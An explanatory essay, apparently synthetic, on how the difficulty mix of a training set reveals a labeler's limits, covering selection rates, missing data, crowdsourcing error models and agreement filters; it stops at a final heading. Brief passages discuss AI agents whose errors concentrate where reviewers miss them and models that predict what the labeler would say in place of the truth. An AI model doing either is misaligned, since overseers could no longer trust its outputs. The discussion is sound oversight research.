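# How the difficulty mix of a training set reveals the labeler's limits

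## How a training set ends up holding what its labeler can judge

Many machine-learning systems learn from labeled examples, such as photographs with the name of the object or exam questions with the correct answer. The labeler may be a person or a machine, and either has limits. People tend to label the examples they can judge and skip the rest, so the examples that end up in a training set carry some information about the labeler.

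Volunteers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, choose which questions to answer and usually skip those they can't. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected roughly 3 million unanswered questions from 80 of these sites, then narrowed them down to 500 to make a hard test for language models (the kind of system behind chatbots). A developer who trains a model on the answered questions gets only those that some volunteer felt able to answer.

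Many of the 3 million questions presumably went unanswered because few people saw them or cared, not because they were beyond the volunteers' reach. Simple rules about age, views and votes removed about 99% of them, and a language model estimated that a domain expert would have, on average, a 78% chance of solving each of the remaining 33,916. A missing answer is therefore only fairly weak evidence of a limit when taken alone.

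What can we infer about a labeler from the mix of easy and hard examples in a training set? Could a model trained on that set learn the labeler's limits along with the subject, and predict what the labeler would say when it should report what is true? Few studies ask either question directly. Most of the evidence comes from related work on test design, annotation and the supervision of AI systems.

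### Labels, pools and errors

A *label* is the answer that goes with a training example, and the *labeler* is the person, team, weaker model or automatic checker that supplies it. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not the labeler knows it. The term assumes that a correct answer exists. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the flaws of human supervision from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explicitly assumes that an AI system's output has a quality that one could know in theory, even if nobody can see it right away. This assumption is harmless for a sum but may be false for the meaning of an ambiguous sentence.

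The *candidate pool* contains every example that could have received a label, before any skipping or filtering. The *selection rule* determines which examples get a label and stay in the training set. On Stack Exchange, it consists mostly of individual users' decisions about whether to reply. The *selection rate* s(x) is the probability that example x gets a label and stays in the training set.

The *difficulty mix* of a training set is its share of easy, medium and hard examples. It follows from the pool and the selection rule together. If a share p(d) of the pool has difficulty d, and examples of that difficulty have an average selection rate s(d), then their share of the training set is

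p(d)·s(d) / Σ p(d′)·s(d′),

where the sum runs over all the levels of difficulty d′. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat test sets in a similar way. They place each of n questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and give it weight 1/n, so that a model's score becomes an average of its accuracy at each difficulty, weighted by where the questions happen to lie. In 10 of the 25 popular tests that they examined, the questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale, on average, to lie evenly along it. Sun and colleagues looked only at tests, but the description carries over to training sets without change.

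The labeler's *competence curve* is accuracy as a function of difficulty, on the supposition that the labeler answers everything. The simplest formula for it comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind standardized exams:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the person or model answering and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the answer is right half the time. Two units of ability to spare bring the chance up to 88%, and a shortfall of two units brings it down to 12%. On yes/no questions a pure guess already succeeds half the time, so there the formula needs an extra guessing term and the curve flattens out at 50%.

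Most of what follows depends on the difference between random and systematic errors. A *random error* is a slip that the same labeler would probably not repeat. A *systematic error* is a wrong label that someone who knew the labeler could have predicted from the example. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal for making AI debates safer to judge, models the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. Asking the same question enough times lets a procedure correct for random error, which is the spread of that distribution, but not for systematic error, where the function itself is wrong on the question.

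If three independent answers are each right with probability 0.9, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if the labeler misunderstands a type of question and gets it right only 40% of the time, the majority of three such answers is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking once. UK AISI lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of such misunderstandings. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues identify one of these biases, favoring what one already believes, as a problem for people who check the work of stronger AI systems.

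### Measuring difficulty

This all assumes that examples have a difficulty, but "hard" can mean several things. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) lists five meanings, each of which suggests a different measurement: only people with special training can solve the problem, people take longer to solve it, they feel less sure of the solution, equally expert people disagree about the solution, or a reliable method exists but costs a lot.

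School grade is the easiest measure of difficulty to get, since many exam questions come with one. It shows when a curriculum covers a topic, which is only loosely related to how often people get the question wrong.

Viewing time is a closer measure of effort. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) flashed photographs at people for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then had them pick the object from a list of 50. They defined an image's difficulty as the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers got it right. The image collections ImageNet and ObjectNet are about equally hard by this measure, although measures that depend on how a model trains rate ObjectNet as much harder.

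Measuring annotator disagreement requires several labels per example. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compute it in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* as one minus the share of the most popular label, so ten annotators who split six, three and one score 0.4. But people can disagree because a sentence has two readings, in which case nobody has made an error and the example isn't difficult in the way a physics problem is.

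A model's loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Loss is easy to compute for millions of examples, but it requires the correct answer in advance, which is a problem for the examples that nobody could label. A related method collects right and wrong answers from many models and fits the item-response formula to them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this with the public results of several thousand language models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, did it with 21 models, on exam questions that also had difficulty ratings from real students.

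These measures often rank the same examples differently. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relation, and a negative number means the order tends to reverse.

| Measures compared | Material | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' results and models' results | US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | Li and colleagues |
| Students' results and models' results | SAT mathematics | 0.39 | Li and colleagues |
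| Number of reasoning steps and models' results | GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 0.49 | Kordi and colleagues |
| Number of reasoning steps and models' results | MATH, competition problems | −0.08 | Kordi and colleagues |
| Annotator disagreement and various model-based measures | SNLI, pairs of sentences | 0.18 to 0.44 | Mickus and colleagues |
| Annotator disagreement and various model-based measures | MNLI, pairs of sentences | −0.02 to 0.25 | Mickus and colleagues |

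The medical exam is the most extreme case. For 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. This lowers the correlation, because questions that nearly every model solves can hardly be ranked by model difficulty.

The human measures are still informative. Hase and colleagues also found low correlations among their seven measures, but the accuracy of the model they tested generally fell as questions got harder on each one. Some evidence even suggests that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted simple linear readouts to the internal activations of 60 models. The best readout recovered the human difficulty ranking of competition problems with a correlation of 0.88, against 0.58 for a model-based ranking of school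 word problems. The two rankings cover different problems, which may explain part of the gap.

The competence curve should use difficulty for the particular labeler. If a language model supplied the labels and an analyst sorts the examples by school grade, a real gap in the data may be spread across every grade and go unnoticed.

### Known limits and blind spots

Suppose a radiologist is labeling chest X-rays for a training set. The radiologist never trained on children's scans and sends them back unread. These scans are a *known limit*, a kind of example that the labeler knows they can't judge and therefore skips, which leaves a gap in the data. The radiologist also confidently mistakes a certain harmless skin fold for a collapsed lung every time. The skin folds are a *blind spot*, a kind of example that the labeler gets wrong with confidence, which adds wrong labels to the data instead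 of leaving a gap.

An outsider with access to the candidate pool can find the gap by counting. Counting cannot reveal the skin folds, because the training set has as many of them as it should. Finding them takes a second source of truth, such as a better radiologist or the patients' later records. UK AISI makes a roughly similar distinction between human errors in known places, which other methods can hopefully handle, and errors in unknown places. For the second group, it proposes assuming only that people are wrong on at most some small fraction ε of questions.

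Sun and colleagues prove that if a test has no questions in some stretch of the difficulty scale, an improvement confined to that stretch can go undetected however often the test is repeated. Their theorem is about tests, but the same reasoning suggests that a model's agreement with its training labels is poor evidence of how it behaves at difficulties where it has no labels. A gap doesn't always mean that the labeler chose to leave out what they couldn't judge. Mayo and colleagues found hard images "essentially missing" from both of their collections, and they suspect that any quick process that requires several annotators to agree will tend to lose such images.

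A labeler's self-knowledge determines which of the two it produces. A labeler who always knew when an answer was unreliable could skip every such case and would have no blind spots. Expertise doesn't guarantee this. Hase and colleagues cite error rates as high as 40% among physics PhDs and PhD students on sufficiently specialized problems. Language models may be worse at knowing their limits. Li and colleagues checked whether models rated as difficult the questions they went on to get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 21 models averaged 0.56, and the best of them, GPT-5, reached 0.67. However, the models were rating difficulty for students, which only indirectly tests whether they know their own limits, and stronger models have appeared since.

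Blind spots may also matter more when the labeler checks work that a model has optimized for approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that under optimization pressure, an AI agent's remaining mistakes are concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument about future research systems, not a measurement, but the mechanism requires only a reviewer with blind spots and a process that selects for approval.

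*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two ways a model trained on such labels could end up answering. A *truth-reporting model* (the paper's "direct translator") answers with what it represents as true, while a *labeler-predicting model* (the "human simulator") answers with what the labeler would say. The labeler-predicting model is a better fit to wrong labels from a blind spot, but the two can fit equally well where every label is correct.

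### An example with 1,000 questions

The discussion from here on uses one example with invented numbers. The candidate pool holds 1,000 yes/no questions, 200 at each of five difficulty levels. The labeler may skip any question.

| Level | Questions in pool | Accuracy if the labeler answers all | Answers submitted | Selection rate | Error rate among submitted | Expected wrong labels | Share of training set |
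|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 200 | 99% | 190 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.95 | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 97% | 180 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 34% |
| 3 | 200 | 90% | 120 | 60% | 3% | 3.6 | 23% |
| 4 | 200 | 70% | 30 | 15% | 10% | 3.0 | 6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 200 | 50% | 4 | 2% | 50% | 2.0 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 81.2% | 524 | 52.4% | 2.2% | about 11 | 100% |

The third column shows the competence curve, and the last column shows the difficulty mix. The two easiest levels make up 40% of the pool but about 71% of the training set.

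The labeler is selective within levels as well as between them. At level 3, it would get 10% of the questions wrong if it answered them all, but only 3% of its submitted answers are wrong, so it can partly tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. It can no longer do this at level 5. It skips 196 of the 200 questions there, which shows it recognizes that the level is too hard, but it does no better than a coin flip on the four it answers.

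Skipping questions makes the labels much more accurate. If the labeler had answered everything, about 18.8% of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, compared with 2.2% of the labels it submitted. Both figures describe the same labeler, so an error rate means little until one knows which questions it covers. UK AISI raises this difficulty about its own ε, since people who are rarely wrong on the questions they normally meet could be wrong on most of an unusual set.

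The table doesn't show whether the eleven or so errors are random. If they are, a second labeler of the same quality would catch most of them. If they all concern one topic that the labeler has misunderstood, someone who knew the labeler could have predicted them, and with enough such examples a model might learn to predict them too.

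## What the missing examples say about the labeler

The table of 1,000 invented questions lists the labeler's selection rates. For a real training set, an analyst has to calculate them, which requires a short formula and access to the candidate pool.

### Recovering the selection rate

Let p(x) be the density of the pool, meaning how common examples like x are in it, and let q(x) be the density of the labeled examples. Bayes' rule extends the formula for the difficulty mix to individual examples:

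q(x) = P(x | labeled) = P(labeled | x)·P(x) / P(labeled) = p(x)·s(x) / E[s],

where E[s] is the average selection rate over the whole pool. Dividing both sides by p(x) gives

q(x) / p(x) = s(x) / E[s].

Anyone who can compare the labeled examples with the pool can therefore recover the selection rate up to a constant.

The formula predates machine learning. In *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, Rao (1984) traces the idea to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1934 studied how researchers' methods of finding cases distort their counts. One of Rao's examples is families in which both parents carry the gene for albinism. Researchers can recognize such a family only if it has an albino child, so s(x) is zero for carrier families without one. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) derive the same formula for data in which only positive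 cases get a label, such as medical records that list the diseases a patient has but not the ones they don't.

In the example, level 1 makes up 36.3% of the training set and 20% of the pool, a ratio of 1.81. Level 5 makes up 0.76% of the training set and 20% of the pool, a ratio of 0.038. The labeler was therefore about 47 times as likely to answer a level-1 question as a level-5 question. Multiplying the five ratios by the constant E[s], which is 524/1,000, gives selection rates of 95, 90, 60, 15 and 2%. An analyst with the raw counts can get these rates faster by dividing 190 by 200, 180 by 200, and so on.

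An analyst who knows the mix of the pool but not its size can calculate the selection rates only up to a constant factor. But no rate can exceed 100%, so the rates for levels 1 to 5 are at most 100, 95, 63, 16 and 2%. These limits are enough to show the labeler's reluctance at level 5. Small counts are a more common problem. Four answers out of 200, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

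Rao also describes a case where the selection depended on something nobody could measure in the missing examples. Archaeologists could measure the capacity of an ancient skull only if it was intact. Rao and colleagues used the intact skulls to relate capacity to length, breadth and height, then predicted the average capacity of the broken ones from whatever measurements were still possible. In at least two collections the intact skulls were smaller on average, which suggests that small skulls survive burial better. An analyst can similarly estimate the difficulty of skipped questions from their text, topic and length, which are available even without a label.

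### The same mix from different labelers

Without the pool, the difficulty mix reveals very little about the labeler. The three labelers in this table behave quite differently but produce the same training set.

| Level | Training set | Pool if the labeler skips hard questions | Pool if the labeler answers everything | Pool if the labeler skips half of levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 200 | 190 | 380 |
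| 2 | 180 | 200 | 180 | 360 |
| 3 | 120 | 200 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 30 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 200 | 4 | 4 |

The labeler in the last column skips some easy questions out of boredom and answers every hard one, yet the mix is still 36, 34, 23, 6 and 1%. Any labeler who answers at least some questions at every level could produce this mix, given the right pool of questions. For a mix q(x) and a selection rate s(x) above zero, that pool has density proportional to q(x)/s(x). A larger training set doesn't help distinguish the three labelers, because their data would still have the same mix.

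Even a complete record of the pool gives only the selection rate, not the reason for it. A question enters the training set only if someone sends it to the labeler, the labeler answers it, and someone keeps the answer. The selection rate is the product of the probabilities of these steps. A rate of 15% could mean that the labeler saw every question and answered 15% of them, or that customers sent in only 15% and the labeler answered them all.

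Differences in access and policy can leave gaps in a training set that look like gaps in the labeler's competence. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that an example may get a label because it is more obviously positive or because it is easier to obtain. Bekker and Davis point out that whether a sick patient sees a doctor depends on their social and economic position as well as their symptoms. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. An outsider might conclude from these records that the doctors can't recognize a healthy patient, when the gap comes from the policy on which results to store. Filters that drop examples on which annotators disagree also create gaps through policy.

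A log of the questions the labeler saw and declined would distinguish some of these causes. A question the labeler opened and skipped is much better evidence of a known limit than one the labeler never saw.

### Skipping and the three kinds of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases by what the chance of a label being missing depends on. Labels are *missing completely at random* if that chance depends on nothing in the data, as when a disk failure wipes a random tenth of them. They are *missing at random* if it depends only on things the analyst has on record, as when a labeler skips long questions and the analyst knows every question's length. They are *missing not at random* if it depends on the missing label itself, even among examples that look identical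 on record.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because data that fit it can have a very lopsided pattern of gaps. It also has more than one definition. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that some statisticians apply the condition only to the gaps that occurred, while others apply it to every pattern of gaps that could have occurred.

When a labeler skips examples that seem difficult, the labels can be missing at random or missing not at random. They are missing at random if the labeler's sense of difficulty depends only on features that the analyst also has. Bekker and Davis describe a model in which a positive example is more likely to be labeled when its "probabilistic gap" is larger. The gap is the probability that an example with those features is positive minus the probability that it is negative. A disease with few symptoms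 has a small gap and more often goes undiagnosed. But labelers usually know something about their own uncertainty that isn't in the dataset, and if they skip examples because of it, the labels are missing not at random.

At level 3, the labeler in the 1,000-question example skips, on average, 16.4 of the 20 questions it would have got wrong (82%), but only 63.6 of the 180 it would have got right (35%). So if the analyst records only the difficulty level, whether an answer is missing still depends on whether it would have been correct, even among questions of the same level, and the data are missing not at random. At level 5, the labeler skips 98% of both kinds, so skipping doesn't depend on whether the answer would have been correct.

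The selection rate measures how willing the labeler is to answer, and estimating the competence curve from it requires an assumption about how well the labeler's doubts track its errors. Suppose an examiner later marks the submitted answers. At level 3, the examiner finds 116.4 correct answers on average, and 80 questions have no answer. The labeler's accuracy at that level is 58% if it would have got all 80 wrong and 98% if it would have got them all right. The true figure is 90%, but the data give no reason to prefer it to any other value in that range. At level 5, the range runs from 1% to 99%.

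Exam researchers face the same problem when students leave questions blank. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda, 2018) treats a blank as the result of not knowing the answer and then deciding not to guess. That decision depends on a separate trait, the propensity to omit, so two students who know the same amount can leave different numbers of blanks.

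There is some evidence that students tend to leave questions blank when they don't know the answer. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, compared several models on the 2018 mathematics results from PISA, an international school assessment. A popular model assumes that once we know a student's ability and general tendency to respond, a blank carries no further information about whether the student would have solved that question. A model without this assumption fitted the data better, and in most countries, so did simply marking every blank as wrong. The link between leaving a blank and not knowing the answer was much stronger for questions where students write their own answer than for multiple choice, perhaps because anyone can guess at multiple choice. If this carries over to annotation, blanks are more informative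 when labelers write out answers than when they choose between two options.

Robitzsch also worries that countries could manipulate a scoring rule that is lenient toward blanks, since students could raise their scores by skipping questions they were unsure of. The 2.2% error rate in the example has the same weakness as a measure of skill, because a labeler could lower it by skipping uncertain examples.

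### Finding blind spots with overlapping labels

The ratio q(x)/p(x) looks normal for a blind spot such as the radiologist's for skin folds, but other people's labels for the same scans may reveal the blind spot.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each labeler's error rates from overlapping labels alone, and applies the method to medical records. The model gives each labeler a *confusion matrix*, which contains the probability of each answer given each true answer. For a yes/no question, this takes two numbers, the chance of saying yes when the truth is no and the chance of saying yes when it is yes. The model also assumes that labelers err independently of each other given the true answer.

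The estimation starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. The analyst computes each labeler's confusion matrix as if the guess were correct, then uses the matrices to compute a new probability for each true label, giving more weight to reliable labelers. The analyst repeats these two steps until the probabilities barely change. Suppose one labeler who is right 95% of the time says yes, and two who are right 65% of the time say no. If yes and no are equally common, the odds in favor of yes are (0.95/0.05) × (0.35/0.65)², or about 5.5 to 1, so yes is the more likely label even though most of the labelers said no.

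Analysts can measure error rates without knowing the true answers, but one labeler's answers are not enough. If 30% of those answers are yes, the labeler could be perfect and the true share 30%. The true share could also be 20%, with the labeler saying yes to 70% of true cases and 20% of false ones. Having several labelers answer the same questions adds information because good labelers agree with each other more than chance would predict. The next table shows the number of unknowns for yes/no questions and the number of independent quantities an analyst can observe.

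| Labelers | Unknown error rates and true shares | Observable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 |
| Two | 5 | 3 |
| Two, each labeling two groups of examples | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 7 | 7 |

A unique solution requires at least as many observable numbers as unknowns, but that alone doesn't guarantee one. Hanada and Futami (2026) give the further conditions in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. Three labelers are enough if they err independently and each one's answers carry some information about the truth. Two are enough if they label two groups with different shares of true cases, such as the patients of two hospitals, and each labeler has the same error rates in both groups. The analyst also has to make an assumption that fixes which answer is yes and which is no, for instance that a certain labeler is better than chance. Otherwise, labelers who are usually right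 can't be distinguished from labelers who are usually wrong about cases whose true answers are the opposite. Hanada and Futami add that with a fixed number of labelers, collecting more examples doesn't generally remove the bias from wrong labels.

The independence assumption is a serious problem when labelers share a blind spot. If three radiologists trained at the same hospital and all mistake a skin fold for a collapsed lung, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence of a collapsed lung. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between annotators doesn't establish that their labels capture the intended concept.

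Even if only one radiologist has the blind spot, the model doesn't show which scans it affects. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, a labeler's response in this model depends on an example only through its true label. If skin folds make up 4% of healthy scans and the radiologist misreads every one, the confusion matrix has a 4% false-alarm rate, the same as for a radiologist who misreads 4% of healthy scans at random. To find the pattern, someone has to look at the scans on which the radiologist and the others disagree.

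### Adding difficulty to the model

Difficulty can also break the independence assumption. Suppose two labelers are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. But if they are perfect on the easy half of the questions and each independently wrong on 40% of the hard half, both are wrong on 8% overall. The Dawid–Skene model cannot represent this correlation.

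GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", does. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give each labeler a skill α and each image a difficulty 1/β, with β above zero. The probability of a correct label is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−αβ).

A labeler with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 62% of the time when β = 0.25. As difficulty grows, accuracy falls toward 50%. A labeler with α = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative α tends to give the opposite of the truth. The item-response formula for exams subtracts difficulty from ability, so a hard enough question can bring accuracy close to zero. GLAD multiplies skill by β, so anyone with positive skill always does at least as well as a coin flip.

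Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labelers, some good and some bad, labeling 1,000 images. All of them labeled the easy half perfectly, but on the hard half the good labelers were right 95% of the time and the bad ones 54%. Their method, GLAD, got 4.5% of the final labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority vote. (The paper puts the ratio of good to bad labelers at 25 to 1, but majority vote could only do this badly if the ratio were reversed.) The researchers also asked online workers whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote and 64% for answering "no" every time.

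It is harder to say what GLAD needs to give a unique answer. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes the identifiability of models with item difficulty and annotator ability as unclear. Some ambiguities follow from the formula. Doubling every α and halving every β leaves every probability unchanged, as does reversing the sign of every α and flipping every true label. Whitehill and colleagues use prior distributions for skill and difficulty, which in effect fix the scale and favor the solution in which most labelers are better than chance. Each image also needs several labels, because one label can't show whether the image was hard.

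GLAD still can't represent a blind spot in an otherwise skilled labeler, because it allows just one α per labeler. The labeler who gets one type of question right only 40% of the time would need a negative α for that type and a positive α for the rest. If most labelers share the blind spot, GLAD will tend to treat those questions as fairly easy and the wrong answer as correct.

GLAD also lets labelers skip images, but its estimates depend only on the labels they gave. *OpinionRank* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) does count skips. It rates labelers by how often they agree with each other, and a labeler who skips an example agrees with nobody on it, so every skip lowers the rating. This penalizes a labeler for knowing its limits. In the 1,000-question example, the cautious labeler would lose credit for all 476 skipped questions, although it would have got about 177 of them wrong.

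An analyst who can get true answers avoids most of these problems. Whitehill and colleagues let the analyst set the label of any image whose true answer is known, which may improve the other estimates. But the checked examples have to include the labeler's blind spot. If scans with skin folds make up 1% of scans, a random check of 100 has a 37% chance of including none.

### Disagreement without error

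Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD both assume that each example has one true label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, with a framework adapted from survey research and psychological testing. It divides labeling error into parts due to the example's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing influences such as tiredness. A further term accounts for consistent differences in what annotators take the right label to be.

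Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the annotators judged all the answers and explanations again, without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues could therefore define an error in two ways, as a departure from the consensus or as an answer that the annotator later rejected.

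The two definitions gave nearly opposite results. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more across sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than across annotators (0.30). When it meant an answer that the annotator later rejected, the figures were 0.05 for pairs and 1.19 for annotators. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, although that figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the annotations. Yet annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous pairs, and mostly stood by their readings even when others disagreed.

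Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in this dataset reflects consistent differences in interpretation. If so, some of what looks like a labeler's systematic error is a defensible answer to an ambiguous question. But the evidence comes from only four annotators and one task, which makes it hard to separate the components of the disagreement. Certain pairs of annotators also tended to accept each other's answers. This could reflect a shared interpretation or, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge, a shared shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences.

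## Skips, agreement checks and other filters in annotation pipelines

Chew and colleagues could study disagreement because their dataset kept all four annotators' answers. Most classification datasets keep a single label per example. An example may be left out of such a dataset because whoever chooses the tasks doesn't select it, a labeler skips it, too few labelers agree on its label, an expert reviewer rejects it, or a final search for errors removes it. Each of these steps changes the difficulty mix, but they can reflect different kinds of limits.

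### Choosing tasks and skipping them

The first exclusions happen before labeling begins. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) notes that Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify images of galaxies, selected galaxies by criteria such as brightness. Faint galaxies are presumably harder to classify, but we can't infer the volunteers' limits from their absence because the volunteers never saw them.

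Labelers then skip some of what they see. The students who labeled CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, were told to leave an image out when in doubt. They earned an hourly wage, so rejecting an image didn't reduce their pay. This probably removed mostly hard images, and their absence reflects the limits the students were aware of. But some images are missing because of a rule. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) quotes an instruction to reject any photograph with two roughly equally prominent objects. A frog sitting on a truck may be easy to recognize, but CIFAR-10 allows only one label per image.

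Some pipelines also discard the record of which questions annotators skipped. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, filters out questions that annotators flagged as unanswerable if the remaining answers are insufficient. Those flags were direct evidence that either the annotators had reached a limit they recognized or the question was bad.

### What an agreement filter keeps

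Many pipelines send each example to several annotators and keep it only if they agree. ImageNet, for example, required a consensus among several online workers for each photograph it included.

Suppose three annotators answer a yes/no question independently, and each picks the majority answer (the one most annotators would give) with probability p. The chance that all three agree is

p³ + (1 − p)³.

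Some pipelines keep a question only if three annotators agree on its label. If there are two possible labels and each annotator independently picks the correct one with probability p, all three agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. For a clear question with p = 0.9, this is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%. For an unclear question with p = 0.6, it is 0.216 + 0.064, or 28%. If the pool has equal numbers of both, about 72% of the training set will be clear questions.

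The filter also makes the remaining questions look more certain. When all three annotators agree, their answer is the majority answer 99.9% of the time at p = 0.9 and 77% of the time at p = 0.6. An unclear question that passes the filter has a unanimous label, just like a clear one, even though at p = 0.6 four in ten annotators would not pick the majority answer.

The majority answer can also be wrong, and when labelers share a weakness, the filter increases the proportion of wrong labels. If each labeler gets a type of question right only 40% of the time, that proportion rises from 60% to 77%.

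The next table shows the filter's effect on the 1,000-question example. Three labelers with the same competence curve as before now answer every question, and their errors are independent.

| Level | Accuracy of each labeler | Chance that all three agree | Questions kept | Share of training set | Error rate among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 99% | 97% | 194 | 30% | under 0.01% |
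| 2 | 97% | 91% | 183 | 28% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 146 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 70% | 37% | 74 | 11% | 7% |
| 5 (hardest) | 50% | 25% | 50 | 8% | 50% |
| All | 81.2% | 65% | 647 | 100% | 4.7% |

The single labeler who could skip questions submitted 524 answers, of which 2.2% were wrong. Requiring three labelers of the same skill to agree took three times the work and produced more than twice the error rate. Most of the errors came from level 5, where all three were guessing between two answers and still agreed a quarter of the time. Three people guessing among ten options would agree only 1% of the time, so unanimity is a much better filter when there are many possible answers.

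The difficulty mix differs too. Levels 4 and 5 make up 19% of this training set, compared with 6% when the labeler could skip. An analyst who didn't know about the two procedures might conclude that the three labelers were more capable than the one who could skip, even though their competence curves are identical.

Developers now run similar filters with models as the annotators. One check in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has several independent solvers re-solve a question and accepts it only if their answers agree. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds tasks for models that operate computers, rejected about 3,100 candidate tasks because model voters found defects or kept disagreeing. The calculation above applies to these filters only if the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models with similar training.

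A pipeline can review items that annotators disagree on instead of deleting them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the Russian company Yandex, describes a test of factual knowledge for which editors independently answered each other's questions, and disagreements prompted further review. This takes more work than deletion, but an unclear question may stay in the test.

### Expert review and suspected errors

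Expert review can catch mistakes that the annotators share, but the labels are then limited by what the expert can recognize. Aitchison reports that the creator of CIFAR-10 personally checked every label the students submitted, so a wrong label could still get through if the creator misread the image too.

SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, shows how hard it is to tell what reviewers did from the difficulty mix alone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, human annotators found no problems in 500 of the original tasks. An experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. Epoch AI, a research group, adds that just three would take more than four hours. The reviewers may have rejected long tasks more often, or the original set may have had few of them. OpenAI also released the annotations for the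 rejected tasks, so anyone can calculate what share of tasks passed at each difficulty level.

A pipeline can also repair examples that fail review instead of removing them. *VADE* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds finance and law tasks from professional sources. A second worker derives each answer without seeing the first analysis, which exposed a defect in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. Expert review found a substantive problem in 6.5% of finance tasks and in 1 of 50 law tasks. The pipeline repairs a task that fails review and sends it back, up to five times. Repair should distort the difficulty mix less than deletion would, if complicated tasks are more likely to contain a mistake.

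The last step is to find labels that seem wrong, often by comparing them with a model's answers. *Magistral* (2025), a paper from the French company Mistral, describes dropping math problems when most of a model's attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference, because the reference is then more likely to be wrong. But the model may also be consistently wrong, in which case the filter deletes a hard problem with a correct label. For programming problems, Mistral sometimes changes the label. If the available solutions largely agree on a result and none of them passes the test, it assumes the test is wrong and replaces the expected result with the most common one. An error shared by most of the solutions would then become the label.

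*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes discarding every math problem that the model DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve in up to eight attempts. People who inspected such problems often found ambiguities or errors introduced when the text was scanned. Others may have been too hard for DeepSeek-R1, so a problem missing from the training set could be either faulty or difficult.

### Aitchison's theory of curated data

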